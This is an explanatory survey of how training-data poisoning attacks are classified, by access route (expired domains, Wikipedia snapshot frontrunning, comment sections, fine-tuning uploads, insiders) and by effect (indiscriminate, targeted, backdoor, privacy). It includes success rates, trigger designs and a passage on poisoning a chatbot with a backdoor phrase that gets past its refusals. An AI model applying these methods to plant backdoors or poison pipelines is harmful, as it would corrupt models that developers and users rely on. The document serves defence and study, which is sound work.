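# Classifying training-data poisoning attacks by their effect on the model

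## What training-data poisoning is

Training-data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds, alters or relabels the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the finished model or the computers that run it, because the damage happens during the developer's own training process. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

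Training-data poisoning differs from careless annotation only in that someone adds the errors deliberately. A model learns from the errors in the same way in both cases.

### How a model learns, and from whose data

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. To train an image classifier, a developer feeds it a photograph that carries a label, such as "lorry". The model outputs a guess, a formula (the loss function) scores how wrong the guess is, and the training algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong. Over many passes through the data, this amounts to a search for the weights θ that make the average loss small:

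(1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is one example, yᵢ is its label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's prediction and L is the loss. The algorithm adjusts the model toward the labels whether or not they are true, so anyone who controls some of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) controls some of the terms in the sum.

Large language models are, if anything, easier for an attacker to poison. They first learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. Anyone whose writing gets into the training set therefore provides both the input and the answer the model is trained to give.

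The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such models in stages. They collect and clean the data, then run pre-training, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and acquires its general knowledge. Much of that data comes from the open internet, and nobody can read it all. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion word fragments of training text. An attacker who publishes something where crawlers will find it may get it into the training data.

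Developers next fine-tune the model on much smaller and more carefully chosen sets, such as instructions paired with good responses. A small set is easier to vet, but each example in it has more influence on the model. Many developers then train on human preferences: people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which output people prefer, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. An attacker could act through the people who compare outputs, since developers often recruit large numbers of them. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) considers all these stages plausible targets, though he calls such attacks on language models already in use largely theoretical.

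Training can continue after a model is released. Some detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks are repeatedly retrained on the plant's operating data because normal readings drift over time. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of faulty sensors while the detector is learning, so that it later treats a real attack as normal. The attacker can do this by influencing what the plant records, without tampering with an archive.

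### Three attacks that resemble it

Training-data poisoning changes what a model learns, whereas an adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a finished model without changing it. Researchers have done both with stickers on stop signs. In an adversarial example that NIST credits to Eykholt and colleagues, a pattern of black and white stickers made an ordinary road-sign classifier misread the sign. Gu and colleagues (2017) instead put stickers on stop signs in the training images, and the model learned to misread signs that carried them. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats this experiment as the first poisoning of a deep neural network, the many-layered kind of model behind most current AI. A poisoner can pick almost any pattern and have the model learn it, while the maker of an adversarial example has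 to find a weakness that already exists.

Indirect prompt injection is easier to mistake for poisoning, because both can start from the same web page. A deployed language model often reads outside material, such as search results or company documents, through the same channel as its instructions. An attacker can hide an instruction in that material and hope the model follows it. This does not change the model's weights, so the effect ends once someone removes the material. But Hershkovitz points out that if a developer later trains on the contaminated documents, the manipulation passes into the weights and stays there.

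The terminology is most confusing for direct tampering with a model's weights. An attacker who trains a model and hands it over, or who edits a model before someone else downloads it, can produce the same hidden behaviour as a data poisoner without touching any dataset the victim holds. NIST classes both kinds of attack as "poisoning attacks" but separates data poisoning from model poisoning. Fendley and colleagues complain that "poisoning" is underspecified, since some researchers use it for corrupted data alone and others also include interference with the training procedure. Hershkovitz's summary counts manipulated models and reference sources as data poisoning, but his formal definition covers only training data. The narrow sense, corrupted training data alone, is more useful here because a victim of data poisoning still has the bad examples and could in principle find them, whereas a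 victim of weight tampering may have no bad examples to find.

The narrow definition leaves out attacks that delete examples, which could keep a model from learning something it should. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all of the literature on language models deals with insertion and substitution, and they call deletion understudied.

### What computer security protects

Security engineers describe damage to a system as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions* defines all three. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. Availability means timely and reliable access to information and the ability to use it.

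These definitions fit a learned model less neatly than they fit a stolen file or a crashed server, because both the dataset and the model trained on it need protection. Read literally, the statute's definition of integrity covers an altered record in a training set, whatever the model later does. Researchers in this field usually apply these terms to the model instead. In NIST's terms, an integrity violation occurs when an attacker forces a system to misperform and produce the outputs the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown occurs when people can no longer get timely and reliable service from it. A model that has become bad at everything falls under availability, on the reasoning that nobody can use it.

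NIST also replaces "confidentiality" with "privacy", because the field's term has to cover leaks of facts about the model itself, such as its weights, as well as facts about the people or things in its training data. "Confidentiality" is still the better-known word outside the field, and the two are interchangeable for most purposes.

### One classifier, 500 images

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The training set holds 100,000 labeled photographs, and an attacker controls both the picture and the label for 500 of them. All numbers in this example are invented.

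The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, here 500 / 100,000, or 0.5%. Some studies give the absolute number of samples instead. The choice can change how alarming a result looks, because 500 images would be 5% of a set of 10,000 but 0.005% of a set of ten million. Hershkovitz considers the absolute number more informative for large language models.

Two further measures describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, ones the attacker has not prepared, that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended. Fendley and colleagues note that accuracy makes sense only for classifiers, so they use the broader term "clean performance" for models that write text. Attack success is also harder to score for these models, because an output can be partly what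 the attacker wanted. For both kinds of model, the success rate needs to be compared with how often an unpoisoned model would do the same thing. If an unpoisoned classifier would have misclassified a fifth of the attacker's chosen vehicles anyway, those errors should not be attributed to the attack.

What can the attacker do with the 500 places?

The attacker could scatter wrong labels over every kind of vehicle in the hope of making the classifier worse across the board, which is indiscriminate poisoning. This is probably a poor use of the wrong labels, because for every term in the sum that pulls the wrong way, 199 pull the right way. NIST observes that plain label-flipping may need a large percentage of the training data to make a model generally unusable, so at 0.5% the attacker may achieve very little. When such an attack does work, it lowers clean accuracy, which is the first thing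 a developer checks.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker concentrates the same 500 photographs on one kind of input, where they have more effect. Suppose 1,000 of the training photographs show one type of army lorry, and the attacker relabels 500 of them as civilian. Half of the classifier's training examples of that lorry are then mislabelled, though the poisoning rate is still 0.5%. If the developer's test images contain the same mix of vehicles, even a classifier that misreads every lorry of this type loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, which a developer who looks only at the total could easily miss. Hershkovitz raises a very similar national-security worry, that a drone-image system could learn to classify enemy vehicles as civilian trucks and so under-report threats.

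The attacker can instead plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a mark painted on the roof, and all 500 poisoned images show military vehicles that carry the mark and the label "civilian". None of the other 99,500 photographs contains the mark, so no clean example contradicts the poisoned ones. The classifier can fit both groups by labelling every marked vehicle "civilian" and classifying every unmarked one correctly, so clean accuracy need not fall. The attack success rate is then the share of marked military vehicles that the classifier labels "civilian". To use the backdoor, somebody must later paint the mark on a real vehicle. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished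 model.

A trigger can be subtler than a mark. For language models, Fendley and colleagues distinguish triggers that are fixed changes to the text, such as an inserted word, from triggers that are properties of the whole passage, such as its sentence structure. A search for odd words would not find the second kind.

The last use of the 500 places is to help the attacker learn whether a particular photograph, perhaps one taken at a secret site, was among the images that other people supplied. Models often give more confident outputs for examples they were trained on, and an attacker who can query the finished classifier may be able to detect the difference. Researchers call this membership inference. The 500 places can help if the attacker fills them with images that make the classifier's output for that photograph depend more heavily on whether it was in the training set. NIST reports that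 two research teams used poisoning in this way to improve a related attack, which infers a general fact about a training set, such as how common some group is in it. Membership inference succeeds when the attacker correctly guesses whether the photograph was in the training set, which a coin toss would do half the time if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

### Two disputes

All four attackers used the same route and the same number of images, so a record of how the data arrived would not tell them apart. Nor would a test of the finished classifier reveal the route. This leads to the first dispute, which is over which feature of an attack to sort by. Hershkovitz mentions two ways of dividing poisoning attacks, by where in the training process they occur and by what the attacker wants, and published taxonomies differ in which they put first. The four attacks are one problem for someone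 vetting a labelling contractor, but they are four problems for an officer who relies on the classifier, who may care very little whether a bad label or an edited weight caused it to misread a lorry.

The second dispute is about law. States generally tolerate spying on one another more than sabotage, and cyber norms apply the same distinction to computers, separating covertly obtaining information from altering or disrupting a system. The attacker who wants to know about the photograph is collecting information, but does it by altering somebody else's training data. The attacker with the painted mark has changed how the classifier works, but nothing goes wrong until a marked vehicle drives past, which may be years later or never. Hershkovitz adds the case of an agent inside a foreign laboratory who inserts the data by hand, which combines poisoning with ordinary espionage tradecraft. It is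 an open question whether the distinction between spying and sabotage can classify cases like these.

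## Sorting attacks by how the attacker reached the data

Suppose the developer of the vehicle classifier learns, before training starts, that 500 of the 100,000 photographs came from a website that changed owners last spring. Even if nobody knows what the new owner wanted, the developer can delete the photographs, stop downloading from the site, and complain to whoever put it on the list of sources.

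Sorting attacks by access route, the way the attacker's data gets into the training set, is useful because a defender can know the route before any harm appears, and even before there is a model to test. The effect shows up only in a trained model, and a backdoor's effect shows up only if somebody happens to try the right input. The defender can also use the route to identify what to secure and which supplier, contractor or website let the data in. Hershkovitz makes a similar argument when he advises governments to assume that some poisoning will get through and to be able to trace data to its origin and judge how far to trust it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US intelligence-research programme on hidden behaviour in models, likewise urges organisations to vet their sources and keep checking where data came from.

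Routes to the data differ in what the attacker must control and know. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes passive manipulation, in which the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web and waits for a crawler to collect it, from active manipulation, in which the attacker can send samples directly to whoever is assembling the dataset.

### Public web pages and expired domains

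For years, most poisoning researchers assumed that an attacker could modify the dataset and studied the damage that would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and examine whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get data into a training set at all.

Their first method, split-view poisoning, exploits the way maintainers distribute large image datasets. LAION-400M is a collection of about 400 million captioned images, but its maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and captions. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the images themselves. Each user downloads the images separately and may receive a different picture from the one the maintainers saw. When a website owner's lease on a domain name lapses, anyone can take over the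 name and decide what every later downloader receives, without needing to know when the download will happen. The attacker must know the list of addresses, which is public, and control at least one domain on it, but cannot change the captions or the list.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten such datasets sat on expired domains that were for sale. The share was generally higher in older datasets. It was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, and 0.71% for LAION-400M, from 2021. But some of COYO-700M's domains had already expired when it was released, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

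This matters only if people still download these datasets. To check, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the traffic for a year. Search crawlers and stray visitors also visit old domains, so the team counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for that dataset. Even by this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

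### Wikipedia and comment sections

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Training sets, however, use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. A malicious edit that is live when the snapshot process copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning. The attacker needs only brief control of a page and a good estimate of when it will be copied, and the snapshot process was regular enough to make such estimates possible.

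The researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history to measure how quickly editors had undone bad changes, and made no edits themselves. After allowing for errors in their own timing, they concluded that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. They concede that this would take a bad edit to every article, which Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would surely prevent. The figure is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit would succeed, about one in fifteen. Of the 35 other language editions they analysed, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

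Wikipedia's importance depends on the training set. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open collection of pre-training text. The first figure counts words and the second counts documents, but the drop is much too large to be explained by that difference.

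Graf and colleagues therefore looked for a route into the rest of the web, and found one in public comment sections. Here the attacker needs the means to post comments in bulk and does not need to know which pages a crawler will visit. Three things have to go right. The page must accept comments, as 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned did. The software that turns web pages into plain text must keep the comment, which it did 71.9% of the time. Then the page must survive the developer's filters for language, quality and so on, and only 5.5% did. Multiplying these gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

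0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13%, or about one attempt in 750. Graf and colleagues simulated the attack by inserting the comments into saved copies of pages, so no live websites were altered. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set, the number that was enough to create a backdoor in an earlier experiment, would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Graf and colleagues consider that within reach of automated commenting.

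They also tested online advertising, a route open to anyone who can pay to put text on other people's pages. It failed completely because the main content of an advert does not appear in the plain text that crawlers save, so it never reaches the training data. This shows the value of studying routes, since one measurement ruled out every attack that relies on adverts, whatever its purpose.

### Routes that need an account, a contract or a job

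*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pre-training, which outsiders can poison by publishing on the web, from later stages of training, where the attacker needs access to some part of the developer's pipeline. The distinction is valid, although some of that access is easy to get.

Developers often download ready-made training data from public hubs, where an attacker with an account can upload a dataset. The attacker controls every example and label in it, but does not know who will use it or what they will mix it with. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, includes attackers who build a good reputation with honest uploads before they introduce a malicious one. Models on the same hubs carry a similar risk, though a poisoned model falls outside data poisoning in the narrow sense. For language models, the exposed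 datasets include the instructions and responses used in fine-tuning. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations often collect these from crowdworkers or open-source volunteers and find them difficult to vet.

Unlike the buyer of an expired domain, who controls the picture but not the caption, a labelling contractor's staff control the label but usually not the picture. They know the customer's categories because they apply them, but they may know nothing about the model or how much other data the customer has.

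Some systems learn from their users, so an attacker needs only an account, or many accounts, to poison the training data. Fake customers can skew a shop's recommendations with fake ratings. In an old attack on the spam filter SpamBayes, the attacker sent messages full of words from legitimate email. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam, and real mail then scored worse. Goldblum and colleagues explain that an attacker who had seen some of the victim's legitimate mail could tailor the attack to it, while one who had not could use a general word list.

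Fine-tuning services let a customer upload examples and receive a customised version of a company's model. The customer controls all the uploaded data but may know very little about the underlying model. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classes this access as control of the model, not merely of its training data. Unless the company reuses the uploads, the damage stays in the customer's version, so to harm anyone else the customer has to get them to use it.

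In federated learning, participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting update to a central server, which combines the updates. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attacker who participates as having complete control over its own data, labels and updates, but holding only a small share of the training data and not knowing what the others hold. Some systems protect privacy by using cryptography to hide each participant's update from the server, which also prevents the server from checking individual updates for tampering. An attacker can poison the data by corrupting its local data and training honestly on it, or poison the model directly by sending a made-up update.

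Developers also train on text that another model has written or rewritten. To exploit this, an attacker must control that model or the material it works from, and must know or guess that the developer uses the model's output. Graf and colleagues ran several kinds of poisoned text through a rewriting step. The rewriting removed the poison from text meant to make a model produce nonsense or repeat instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change what a model asserts kept their meaning.

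Insiders have the widest control and usually the best knowledge. An employee who prepares the data may be able to change examples, labels, filters or the list of sources, and knows what checks the organisation runs. Someone with that employee's password is almost as well placed. Carlini and colleagues exclude insiders because they assume that everyone who maintains or collects a dataset behaves honestly. MITRE recommends letting only approved users reach the training data.

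### Three ways of recording access

MITRE built *ATLAS* for security teams, so its main headings are stages of an intrusion, such as gaining initial access or staying in the system. Under each heading are techniques an attacker might use. In the July 2026 version, a single technique covers all training-data poisoning, and one sentence in its description lists targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, degraded performance and backdoors. Compromise of the AI supply chain, by contrast, has six subdivisions: hardware, software, data, models, stores of packaged software, and the tools that AI agents use. There are further entries for acquiring domains and for publishing poisoned datasets. This structure helps a security team work out where to look, but the team can learn little from it about how poisoned models differ from one another.

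Vassilev and colleagues put the attacker's goal first and use access as a second way of dividing attacks. They list six capabilities an attacker may have against a system that makes predictions:

- control of training data
- control of the model
- control of the inputs to the finished model
- control of source code
- the ability to send queries
- a "label limit", which is really a restriction: the attacker can change examples but not their labels

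An attacker who takes over an expired domain faces this kind of limit on labels. Attackers are classified separately by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and design, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between.

Vassilev and colleagues organise the supply-chain section of their generative AI chapter by route. They group poisoned data with poisoned models, plugins and other third-party parts because all of these reach a developer from outside. In the index at the front, however, the supply-chain heading contains only model poisoning, and data poisoning appears under the goals of the attack. They have in effect sorted data poisoning both by route and by goal, which seems to reflect the difficulty of using a single scheme more than carelessness.

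Goldblum and colleagues divide attacks mainly by when the attacker needs access. Some attacks require access only to the training data, while backdoor attacks also require control over inputs the model receives after training. Backdoors can therefore be defined by access as well as by the model's behaviour, which is how most people would define them. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), another survey, lists each published attack in a table with columns for the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, without making any one of these the main division.

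The attacker's knowledge should have its own column because an attack that works in the laboratory may fail without that knowledge. Goldblum and colleagues report that one family of targeted attacks is brittle when the attacker does not know the design of the victim's model or how the victim trains it. The need for this knowledge gives developers only limited protection, since many of them start from the same few public models and an outsider can often guess which one.

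### One route, many payloads

The main objection to sorting attacks by route is that the same route can carry any payload, as the four attackers with their 500 photographs illustrate. Carlini and colleagues themselves supply the best evidence. They found LAION-400M images on domains that anyone could have bought for a total of $1,000, replaced 1,000 of them in a local copy (0.00025% of the dataset), and trained an image-and-text model on the result. In one version of the experiment, they tried to make the model mistake a chosen picture for some other object, which worked 60% of the time. In another, with the same route, budget and number of images, they tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent, which worked more than 90% of the time.

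"Any payload" is a slight exaggeration. An attacker who cannot change the captions has fewer options than one who can, and the rewriting test shows that a pipeline may stop one kind of poison but let another through. Within those limits, the objection is correct, and a defender who wants to know what a model will do needs information other than how the attacker reached the data.

But defenders have to act before they know the payload. A developer downloading a dataset has no model behaviour to examine yet, but can check that the files are the right ones. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. If the maintainers publish a hash of each image as they first saw it, the downloader can discard any image that doesn't match, regardless of what it was meant to teach the model.

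After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began to include fingerprints of their images. The team also added an option to check images against these fingerprints to the download tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. For Wikipedia, they suggested delaying each snapshot so that it could include editors' corrections. Waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

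Checking images against fingerprints can discard many harmless ones, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would therefore discard more than 60% of the images still online. This may be why three large datasets released after the warning did not include fingerprints. The method does not work for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare against.

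Harmless changes also weaken the claim that the route can be known in advance. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used their method on LAION-400M. About 175 million of its images had changed within months of its release, and when the team examined a few thousand of the affected domains, none looked malicious. A developer can find out that an image has changed since it was listed, but the change will almost always be harmless.

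Responsibility is also harder to assign than the argument for sorting by route implies. When a poisoned image comes from an expired domain, the former owner let the domain lapse, the dataset's maintainers may not have published a fingerprint for the image, the download tool may not have checked one, and the developer trained on the image anyway. FaceScrub and PubFig did provide fingerprints, but nearly all the third-party download scripts ignored them. Any legal rule that depends on unauthorised access is hard to apply to an attacker who bought a lapsed domain or edited an open encyclopedia, because neither involves a break-in.

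Sorting attacks by route is still useful for prevention. A defender can stop downloading from a bad source without assigning blame exactly, and some checks are worth running even if most of the files they reject are innocent. Sorting by route is much less useful to a developer who has already trained on the 500 photographs, because blocking the route protects the next model but doesn't remove what the current one learned.

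## Sorting attacks by what the model does afterwards

A developer who has already trained on the 500 photographs needs to know what the classifier now gets wrong. If the attacker scattered wrong labels at random, it may get almost nothing wrong. If the attacker taught the classifier to treat the roof mark as a sign of a civilian vehicle, anyone can disguise a tank from it by painting on the mark. Sorting by route could put these two attacks in the same class, although only the second is a serious danger.

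The argument for sorting by effect is that poisoned data does harm only through what a model trained on it does. The severity of the harm and the way to test the model both depend on that behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues arrange the defences in NIST's taxonomy by the kind of misbehaviour. Ordinary performance figures usually reveal poisoning that makes a classifier worse in general. Targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against, and they cite an impossibility result for attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs, such as every photograph of one type of lorry. For backdoors, a defender can try to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model or inspect the model for signs of one. None of these tests would show that a model leaks facts about its training data. To measure leaks, developers plant artificial records in the data and check how much of them the model reveals.

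The repair also depends on the misbehaviour. A developer who finds a backdoor can prune parts of the network or train it further. A developer can guard against leaks with differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example influences the model, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. Knowing the misbehaviour can also help investigators find the attack's route. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which starts from an attack on a deployed model and traces it back to the training examples responsible.

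### From eight classes to three

Researchers worked out an early version of this scheme for spam filters and intrusion detectors. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe each attack by three independent properties:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits weaknesses that the model already has.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter, while an availability attack makes the filter block something harmless.
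- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

The three properties have two options each, which gives eight classes. All poisoning is causative, so it covers only four of them. A spammer might train a filter to let through one planned advert, or any of many variants of it. A dishonest merchant might train a rival's filter to block a particular order, or most of the rival's legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues add that the properties, especially specificity, are matters of degree.

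A year later, several of the same researchers revised the scheme in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares its title with the NIST report. The paper added privacy as a third security violation and redefined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, of both kinds, that the system becomes effectively unusable.

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor classes. They treat indiscriminate poisoning as a violation of availability and the other two as violations of integrity. This ties the type of violation to whether the attack is targeted, whereas Barreno and colleagues classified the two properties separately. The merchant who trains a filter to block one order has carried out a targeted availability attack under the 2010 scheme, but an integrity attack under the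 newer one. Neither classification is wrong, but anyone who compares counts of "availability attacks" across papers should check which definition each paper uses.

An availability attack can make a model slower to respond without lowering its accuracy. Cinà and colleagues mention one such attack, "sponge" poisoning, and point out that it suits a dishonest contractor who trains models for other people, since the customer would probably notice an inaccurate model.

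Vassilev and colleagues group attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy, and add misuse as a fourth for models that generate text or images. In misuse, the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. An attacker could do this through poisoning, by planting a backdoor phrase that lets anyone who types it get answers to requests a chatbot would normally refuse.

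### Models that write text

These classes work best when the model's task has a right answer. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, argue that the usual division into targeted and untargeted attacks does not cover models that write text. For example, a poisoned model could summarise a speech with a hostile slant and still get every fact right.

Their objection is easy to misread because they use "targeted" in another sense. Barreno and colleagues use the word to describe the inputs the attacker cares about, while Fendley and colleagues use it to describe the output. In the second sense, a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it gives any wrong label. The distinction disappears when the only labels are "military" and "civilian", because each input has only one wrong label.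 If the classifier also had to recognise ambulances and fire engines, an attacker could want army lorries labelled as ambulances in particular, or could accept any wrong label. Cinà and colleagues avoid the confusion by recording separately which samples the attack affects and which errors it causes.

For text, Fendley and colleagues replace the pair with concrete tasks and meta-tasks. A concrete task is a fixed change to the output, such as a chosen label or an inserted word. A meta-task is a property the output should have, such as containing an insult. The attacker supplies a function φ that scores each output from 0 to 1 for this property, and the attack success rate is the average score. Unlike a count of right and wrong labels, this rate can include partial success on a single output.

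Besides fixed triggers and meta-triggers such as sentence style, they allow an "identity trigger", which leaves the input unchanged. The attacker then expects the behaviour on a chosen group of ordinary inputs, such as everything that discusses politics. This makes targeted poisoning a special case of a backdoor, and the boundary between the two is unclear for language models. Vassilev and colleagues, for example, mention a "trigger word or phrase" while describing targeted poisoning. A workable way to separate them is by who has to supply the feature that triggers the behaviour. If ordinary users will supply it just by asking about a subject, the attack is better treated as targeted, because the behaviour will turn up in normal use. It is a backdoor if the attacker has to arrange for the feature to appear, as with the painted roof.

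| Scheme | How it divides attacks | Worse overall | Wrong on chosen inputs | Obeys a trigger | Gives up information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreno and colleagues | Influence, security violation, specificity | Indiscriminate; integrity or availability, depending on the error | Targeted; integrity or availability, depending on the error | No class of its own | Absent; added in 2011 |
| *Wild Patterns Reloaded* | Three classes of poisoning | Indiscriminate (availability) | Targeted (integrity) | Backdoor (integrity) | A possible goal, but no class |
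| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacker's goal, then method | Availability | Integrity | Integrity; also privacy for generative models | Privacy |
| Fendley and colleagues | Choices the attacker makes, and measures of the result | A fall in clean performance | Identity trigger | Fixed trigger or meta-trigger | No separate class |

### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker cannot set the model's weights directly but can choose some of the data, and so has to work out which data would lead training to weights that suit the attacker. Cinà and colleagues write this as a problem with two levels, one inside the other. In slightly simplified notation:

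choose P from Δ to maximise A(θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimises ℓ(D ∪ P, θ)

D is the clean training data, P is the poisoned data, and D ∪ P is the two combined. In the vehicle example, D has 99,500 photographs and P has 500. Δ is the collection of all poisoned sets the attacker could supply. ℓ(S, θ) is the average loss of a model with weights θ on a set S of labelled examples. The developer's training solves the inner problem and produces the weights θ*. A is the attacker's objective, a score for how well those weights serve the attacker.

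In this formula, the access route determines which pictures and labels the attacker can change, and therefore Δ. The effect corresponds to A, which we cannot work out from Δ.

For indiscriminate poisoning, the objective is

A(θ*) = ℓ(V, θ*)

V is a set of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that represent the inputs the classifier will receive later. The attacker wants the loss on V to be high, but the developer's training lowers the loss on clean photographs of the same kind, so the objectives at the two levels conflict.

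For targeted poisoning, it is

A(θ*) = −ℓ(V, θ*) − ℓ(T, θ*)

T contains new photographs of the army lorry, each with the label the attacker wants, "civilian". The minus signs are there because the attacker now wants the losses on both V and T to be low. A low loss on V means the classifier still performs well on ordinary photographs, and a low loss on T means it calls the lorry civilian. These aims conflict slightly, because V also contains a few correctly labelled photographs of that lorry.

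For a backdoor, only the second set changes:

A(θ*) = −ℓ(V, θ*) − ℓ(Tₘ, θ*)

Tₘ contains photographs of military vehicles with the mark on the roof, again labelled "civilian". No photograph in V shows the mark, so the two terms do not conflict. For a model that writes text, the attacker can replace the loss on Tₘ with the average of φ over the model's outputs, and maximise that instead.

Cinà and colleagues give no formula for privacy because they knew of no poisoning attack that violated it. Others were already working on one. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite research from 2022 in which poisoning made membership inference easier. The natural objective for the attacker who wants to know about the photograph from the secret site is

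A = Pr(g = m)

Here m is 1 if the photograph was in D and 0 if it was not, g is the attacker's guess after querying the classifier, and Pr is the probability that g and m agree. The objective depends on two possible models, one trained with the photograph and one without it, because the attacker needs them to respond differently. It does not include V or require the classifier to make any extra mistakes, though an attacker who wants to stay hidden might add a term for ordinary accuracy.

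Attackers seldom solve these problems exactly. Scoring one candidate for P means training a model on it, which is slow and expensive for a large network. Attackers also rarely know all of D, so they work with a substitute dataset or model and hope the result carries over. Many published attacks skip the search and use a fixed trigger or plain relabelling, as the attackers with the 500 photographs do. Cinà and colleagues note that fixed triggers need less computing but may work less well and be easier to detect.

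### One attack under two headings

Vassilev and colleagues list data poisoning of generative models under both availability and integrity in the index to their report, and backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy. They explain that some attacks appear several times because the same technique can serve different goals.

They are right about this. "Data poisoning" describes how the attacker interferes, "availability" describes what the victim loses, and "backdoor" describes when the behaviour appears. A trigger could violate integrity by making a model give a wrong answer, privacy by making it repeat private text, or the restrictions on misuse by making it ignore its safety rules. Vassilev and colleagues' diagram of attacks on generative models also places backdoors under misuse, though the index lists only prompt injection there.

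Attacks can be divided into four classes by whether the poisoned model gets worse overall, makes errors on chosen inputs, responds to a trigger or leaks information. These classes can overlap because the first three differ mainly in which inputs set off the bad behaviour, while the fourth is defined by the behaviour itself. For example, a backdoor that leaks private text belongs to both the third and fourth classes. The division is still convenient, since most published attacks fit one class well enough.

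The index numbers its entries inconsistently. Each entry's identification number begins with a code for a goal: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy. Data poisoning keeps its availability number, 013, when it appears under integrity, and backdoor poisoning keeps its integrity number, 023, when it appears under privacy. Yet model poisoning has a different number under each of its three headings. So a number sometimes identifies a method and sometimes a method combined with a goal.

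This could matter in practice. In a presentation of the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the index would help companies build products that check compliance. Someone who saw only "013" in such a product's records could not tell whether poisoning had made a model useless or taught it one chosen error. Separate fields for method and goal would solve this problem. Vassilev and colleagues may revise the index anyway, because NIST announced in June 2025 that the index's first page contains an error.

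Wang and Luan instead classify attacks by whether they run from data to model, as poisoning does, or from model to data, as membership inference does. An attacker who poisons a dataset to learn what else is in it does both. Wang and Luan acknowledge such interactions, and cite a case in which a backdoor instead hindered a later attack by making the model harder to copy. Their scheme helps show how one attack can prepare or obstruct another, but it cannot assign every attack to a single category either.

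### What the attacker wanted, what the model learned and what happened

"Effect" can mean three things. The intended effect, written A in the formulas, is what the attacker wants the model to do. The learned effect is what the trained model does. The consequence is what happens in the world because someone used the model.

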